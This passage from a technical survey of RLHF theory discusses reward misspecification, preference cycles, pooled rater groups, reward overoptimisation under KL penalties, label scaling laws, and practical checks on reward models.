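where d is again the eluder dimension and N the number of candidate rewards. The first term is the old logarithmic bound. The second adds ζ²/λ in every round, forever.

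That second term can reflect a real loss. If λ = 1 and the reference policy produces the three lengths equally often, a policy trained on a flat score stays where it started and falls 0.12 short of the best regularised value in every round. The bound allows a shortfall of 0.25, ignoring constants.

The smaller ζ is, the later the problem appears. With d = 10 and a logarithm of about 20, the two terms are equal after 20,000 rounds at ζ = 0.1 and after two million at ζ = 0.01. A team with few labels may therefore never notice that its reward model is too simple, but if it keeps buying labels, the extra ones eventually stop helping. A larger reward model reduces ζ but usually increases d and N, so it needs more labels to begin with. In tasks with H steps, the misspecification term is also multiplied by H³.

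Hong and colleagues analyze numerical rewards and leave comparisons to future work. Their algorithm also needs the value of ζ as an input, although they describe a less efficient version that tries several guesses. For language models, one absurd string that the reward model scores badly makes ζ large, even if the policy never writes that string. Hong and colleagues list defining a measure based on the policy's own responses as an open problem.

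### Preferences that form a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model can fail even when every rater is perfectly consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the Condorcet paradox, a standard example from voting theory. Suppose one third of raters rank three responses A > B > C, another third rank them B > C > A, and the rest rank them C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward can agree with all three majorities, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

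A program will still fit a reward to cyclic preferences. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards are equal, and the model predicts 50% for each pair when the true figure is 67%. If people compare only A with B and B with C, each fitted difference is log 2, and the model predicts that 80% will prefer A to C, when only 33% do. Leaving out a different pair would give B or C the highest reward. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that when preferences are cyclic, the choice of comparisons in RLHF can determine which response the policy learns to give.

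Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a reward function can rank every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The Bradley-Terry model can still get the percentages wrong when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 51% prefer A to C. Given the first two percentages, the model would predict 69% for the last pair.

Liu and colleagues find that, with three responses, about 6% of all possible mixtures of the six rankings produce a preference cycle. With n responses and at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 as n grows. They conclude that reward-based methods cannot fully represent human preferences.

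This theorem is weaker evidence against RLHF than it sounds. It assumes that each labeller draws a ranking at random, either with all rankings equally likely or from the Luce model. The Luce model gives each response a weight and fills the ranking from the top with probabilities proportional to the weights. A random person then prefers response i to response j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j), which is the Bradley-Terry model with reward log w, so the population has no cycle. Cycles appear in the majority votes of a small panel because a few random votes often go against the true majority. Evidence of cycles in whole populations must come from data, and Liu and colleagues cite one example from earlier work.

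A cycle may also be harmless. In another of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53% of the votes. A reward fitted to equal numbers of all comparisons ranks responses by their total share of wins, so it puts the fourth response first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result that if a single evaluator labels each pair, RLHF chooses a response that wins all its comparisons, when there is one. But a single evaluator's vote may differ from what most people prefer.

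### Pooling two groups of raters

Disagreement between groups of raters causes problems even when their preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose half the raters want detail and give detailed, medium and brief answers rewards of 3, 2 and 0. The other half want brevity and give the same answers rewards of 0, 2 and 3. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model.

| Comparison | Detail group | Brevity group | Pooled |
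|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed preferred to medium | 73% | 12% | 42.5% |
| Medium preferred to brief | 88% | 27% | 57.5% |
| Detailed preferred to brief | 95% | 5% | 50% |

The fitted reward for the medium answer is 0.3 higher than for the other two, which are tied. Neither group's favourite comes first, and the small gap does not reflect how strongly both groups feel. The medium answer may be a sensible compromise if the system cannot tell who is asking. If it can, the pooled reward still lacks the information needed to give each group the answer it prefers.

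Collecting more pairwise labels doesn't help identify a mixture of preferences. If half the people rank the answers detailed, medium, brief and half rank them in reverse, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank them medium, detailed, brief and half in reverse, so pairwise labels can't distinguish the two cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports the general result that pairwise choices cannot identify the mixture of preferences behind them, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

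*PEBS* (2026), a study of how raters use a scale from 0 to 100, reaches a similar conclusion from data. Raters use the scale differently, so a reward model fitted to all raters' scores describes an average rater who matches no individual. The model can be accurate overall but predict individual raters less well.

### What a general preference model costs

In Nash learning from human feedback, which Wu and colleagues study, two policies play a game that needs no reward, only the probability that people prefer one response to another. Without a KL penalty, the game's solution in the Condorcet example gives each of A, B and C a third of the time. Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, the solution is a single response exactly when that response beats every other by a majority. Otherwise it mixes several responses, so those favoured by a minority still appear.

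The guarantee by Wu and colleagues for this setting has the same fast rates as their Bradley-Terry result, but with much larger constants. For offline data, both label counts have the form

constant × coverage × log(number of candidates) / ε.

At λ = 1 the constant is about 120 under the Bradley-Terry model and 95,000 for general preferences. At λ = 0.5 they are about 1,800 and 2.3 billion. These are upper bounds, so the true gap may be far smaller. General preferences also still require realisability, meaning that the true preference function must be among the candidates, and a function of two responses can be more complicated than a function of one.

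*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that early pairwise models can represent cycles, but the computation they need to rank responses grows with the square of the number of responses. For 16 responses, a reward model computes 16 scores, while a pairwise model judges 120 pairs.

### A reward under pressure

A frozen reward model saves labels only if training keeps using it long after people have given them. During that time the policy changes, and training steers it towards responses that score highly, including those the reward model overrates.

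Suppose true rewards and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a program picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses, that response will have an average score of about 4.6 but an average true reward of only about 2.3, because half of the score is error. Picking from more responses still raises the true reward, but more slowly than the score.

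The true reward can fall while the reward model's score keeps rising if the model's largest errors are on bad responses. This is called overoptimisation. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a flaw that the reward model scores above any response without it. The highest-scoring of 10 responses will have this flaw about 1% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 almost always will. Overoptimisation also depends on the number of labels. Among 500 random pairs, about one contains the flaw, which is too few to correct the model, while among 60,000 pairs, about 120 do.

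A KL penalty limits the damage only if the errors aren't too extreme. If a response has a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken score of 1,000, a policy that gives it 1% of the time raises the average score by 10, with a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.08. Hong and colleagues mention such heavy-tailed errors as a case in which KL regularisation alone can fail.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the effect of moving away from the labelled data. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated value that comes from the reward model is at most

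C · √L.

This has the same form as the bound by Song and colleagues, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training data. C is now the root mean square of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each prompt and response, taken over that data, instead of the largest ratio. It is 1 if the probabilities have not changed.

If a response made up 1% of the old data and the policy now gives it half the time, C is about 5. A typical error of 0.1 could then become an error of 0.5 in the policy's value. Tang and colleagues also split C into a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. If programming questions made up 1% of the labelled prompts but are half of what users ask, the prompt factor is also about 5. Together the two factors can make C as large as 25. The bound is then 2.5, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

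When the reward error falls as 1/√n, compensating for a factor of 25 by labelling more of the old data would take 625 times as many labels. Labelling current responses to current prompts reduces C itself, which is another reason to collect labels online, though Tang and colleagues derive no rule for how many to collect. A developer also can't determine L directly from the labels, because comparisons don't show the true rewards.

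The full bound has two more terms. One is the sampling error from testing the policy on a limited number of prompts and responses, which developers can reduce without human labels. The other comes from clipping, a common way to cap extreme values of log(π/π_ref) when estimating the KL penalty. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but changes the objective, and more data cannot remove that difference.

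### How much optimisation can the labels support?

In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimisation using a large reward model in place of human raters. The true reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. They also varied the number of labels but found no clean rule for its effect.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. If people give M labels and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from the reference, the average gain in true reward is at most

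σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. Even someone who knew all their rewards could do no better than pick the best one. The logarithm appears because the best of m normal draws lies only about σ√(2 log m) above the average. Aouad and colleagues also construct a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit, with either noisy Bradley-Terry labels or error-free ones. The two limits suggest letting K grow to about log(pM), because a smaller K wastes labels and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

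The researchers tested the formula with labels simulated by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these labeled comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, every small model picked the best of N responses, and the researchers recorded the highest true reward that any N achieved. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

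The peak therefore rises very slowly. Between 600 and 300,000 labels, √log M grows by only 40%. This supports the claim that a few labels can achieve a lot, but it also means that the next few hundred thousand add little.

The exact form is less certain than these figures suggest. A line in log M explained 99.0% for the same model, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √log M. With noise-free labels, √log M was more clearly the better fit for the larger models. The experiment also supports the formula better than the explanation behind it. In the theory, a label on one response carries no information about any other, so a policy could not improve on unlabelled prompts. The experiment tested only such prompts, so the gains must have come from the networks' ability to generalise.

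Aouad and colleagues report how high the true reward gets, but not how fast it falls afterwards. They also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool instead of training a policy. This limits the KL divergence to about 8 when choosing the best of 8,192 responses, far below the 49 of Song and colleagues' summarisation policy.

### Theorems that nobody can run

Many guarantees assume that a program can solve optimisation problems that are impractical for large networks. Optimistic algorithms must find the policy with the greatest uncertainty, or the most favourable reward that still fits the labels. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that maximising such an uncertainty bonus is intractable even with few states and known transitions. The bonus is largest at a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. With 20 states and 4 actions there are about a trillion such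 policies, and no known method finds the best one efficiently in general.

For language models, Chen and colleagues describe a bonus that favors rewards under which the best policy has a high value. Each candidate reward has its own best policy, so solving the problem exactly would require training a new policy for every candidate, which XPO avoids. Li and colleagues found that a related bonus has no effect under the KL penalty, and it can also fail under a wider family of similar penalties.

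In a small simulation of general preferences, with only six possible responses, Wu and colleagues wanted to compare greedy sampling with an earlier optimistic method. Even at that size, they found the method too heavy to implement as published, so they replaced it with a tournament that picks the best of several samples. Greedy sampling kept up with this substitute, but the test did not include the original algorithm, which is the one with the guarantee. The theorem for greedy sampling also assumes an exact fit to the labels.

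Ensembles usually replace the set of all plausible rewards, but their disagreement isn't a confidence bound, because it can reveal a shortage of data but not an error that all the members share. For example, suppose 100 reward models can only represent the score as a linear function of length. With enough balanced labels, they will all learn to give every length the same score, and their disagreement will shrink to zero even though each model is wrong by 0.5.

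### Checks on a real project

The most direct check is to have people label a few hundred pairs of responses from the current policy, keep those pairs out of training, and measure how often the reward model predicts which response people chose. With 500 pairs and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. A comparison with the accuracy on 500 older pairs will reveal a drop of 6 points or more, but not a drop of 2.

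A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the reward model has got worse. As a policy improves, its responses become more alike, and people also find them harder to rank. Some pairs therefore need labels from two people, to measure how often raters agree. If two independent raters agree with probability a, the best possible accuracy lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed 72% of the time, which puts the limit between 72% and 83%. A reward model that is right 70% of the time may be close to the limit on one set of pairs and far below it on another.

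Annotator agreement has to be measured on individual pairs. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two groups of annotators often disagreed about the same items, yet their judgements produced the same ranking of six language models. Two experts who judged the same item gave different answers 50.1% of the time, with ties allowed. Some datasets don't allow this check because no two people judged the same item.

Developers who record who gave each label can look for groups with different tastes. They can also look for cycles by asking about all three pairs in a set of three responses. One vote per pair isn't enough, because random votes would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. With 100 people per pair, the standard error is 5 percentage points, which is small enough to recognise majorities of two thirds.

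Plotting performance against label count takes more work but shows how much extra labels help in practice. The developer fits reward models to an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the labels, optimises against each at several KL weights, and has people judge the results. The best KL weight at each size shows how much optimisation the labels support. If the rule by Aouad and colleagues holds, each doubling of the labels improves performance by almost the same amount, so the curve should be nearly straight when label count is on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis it will look flat even when nothing is wrong.

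If the curve flattens on the logarithmic axis as well, two more runs help find the cause. A larger reward model trained on the same labels should do better if the old one was too simple. Replacing some of the old labels with an equal number on responses from the current policy should help if its responses have become unlike the ones labeled earlier. If neither helps, the raters may disagree too much for any single reward to improve on the current one.
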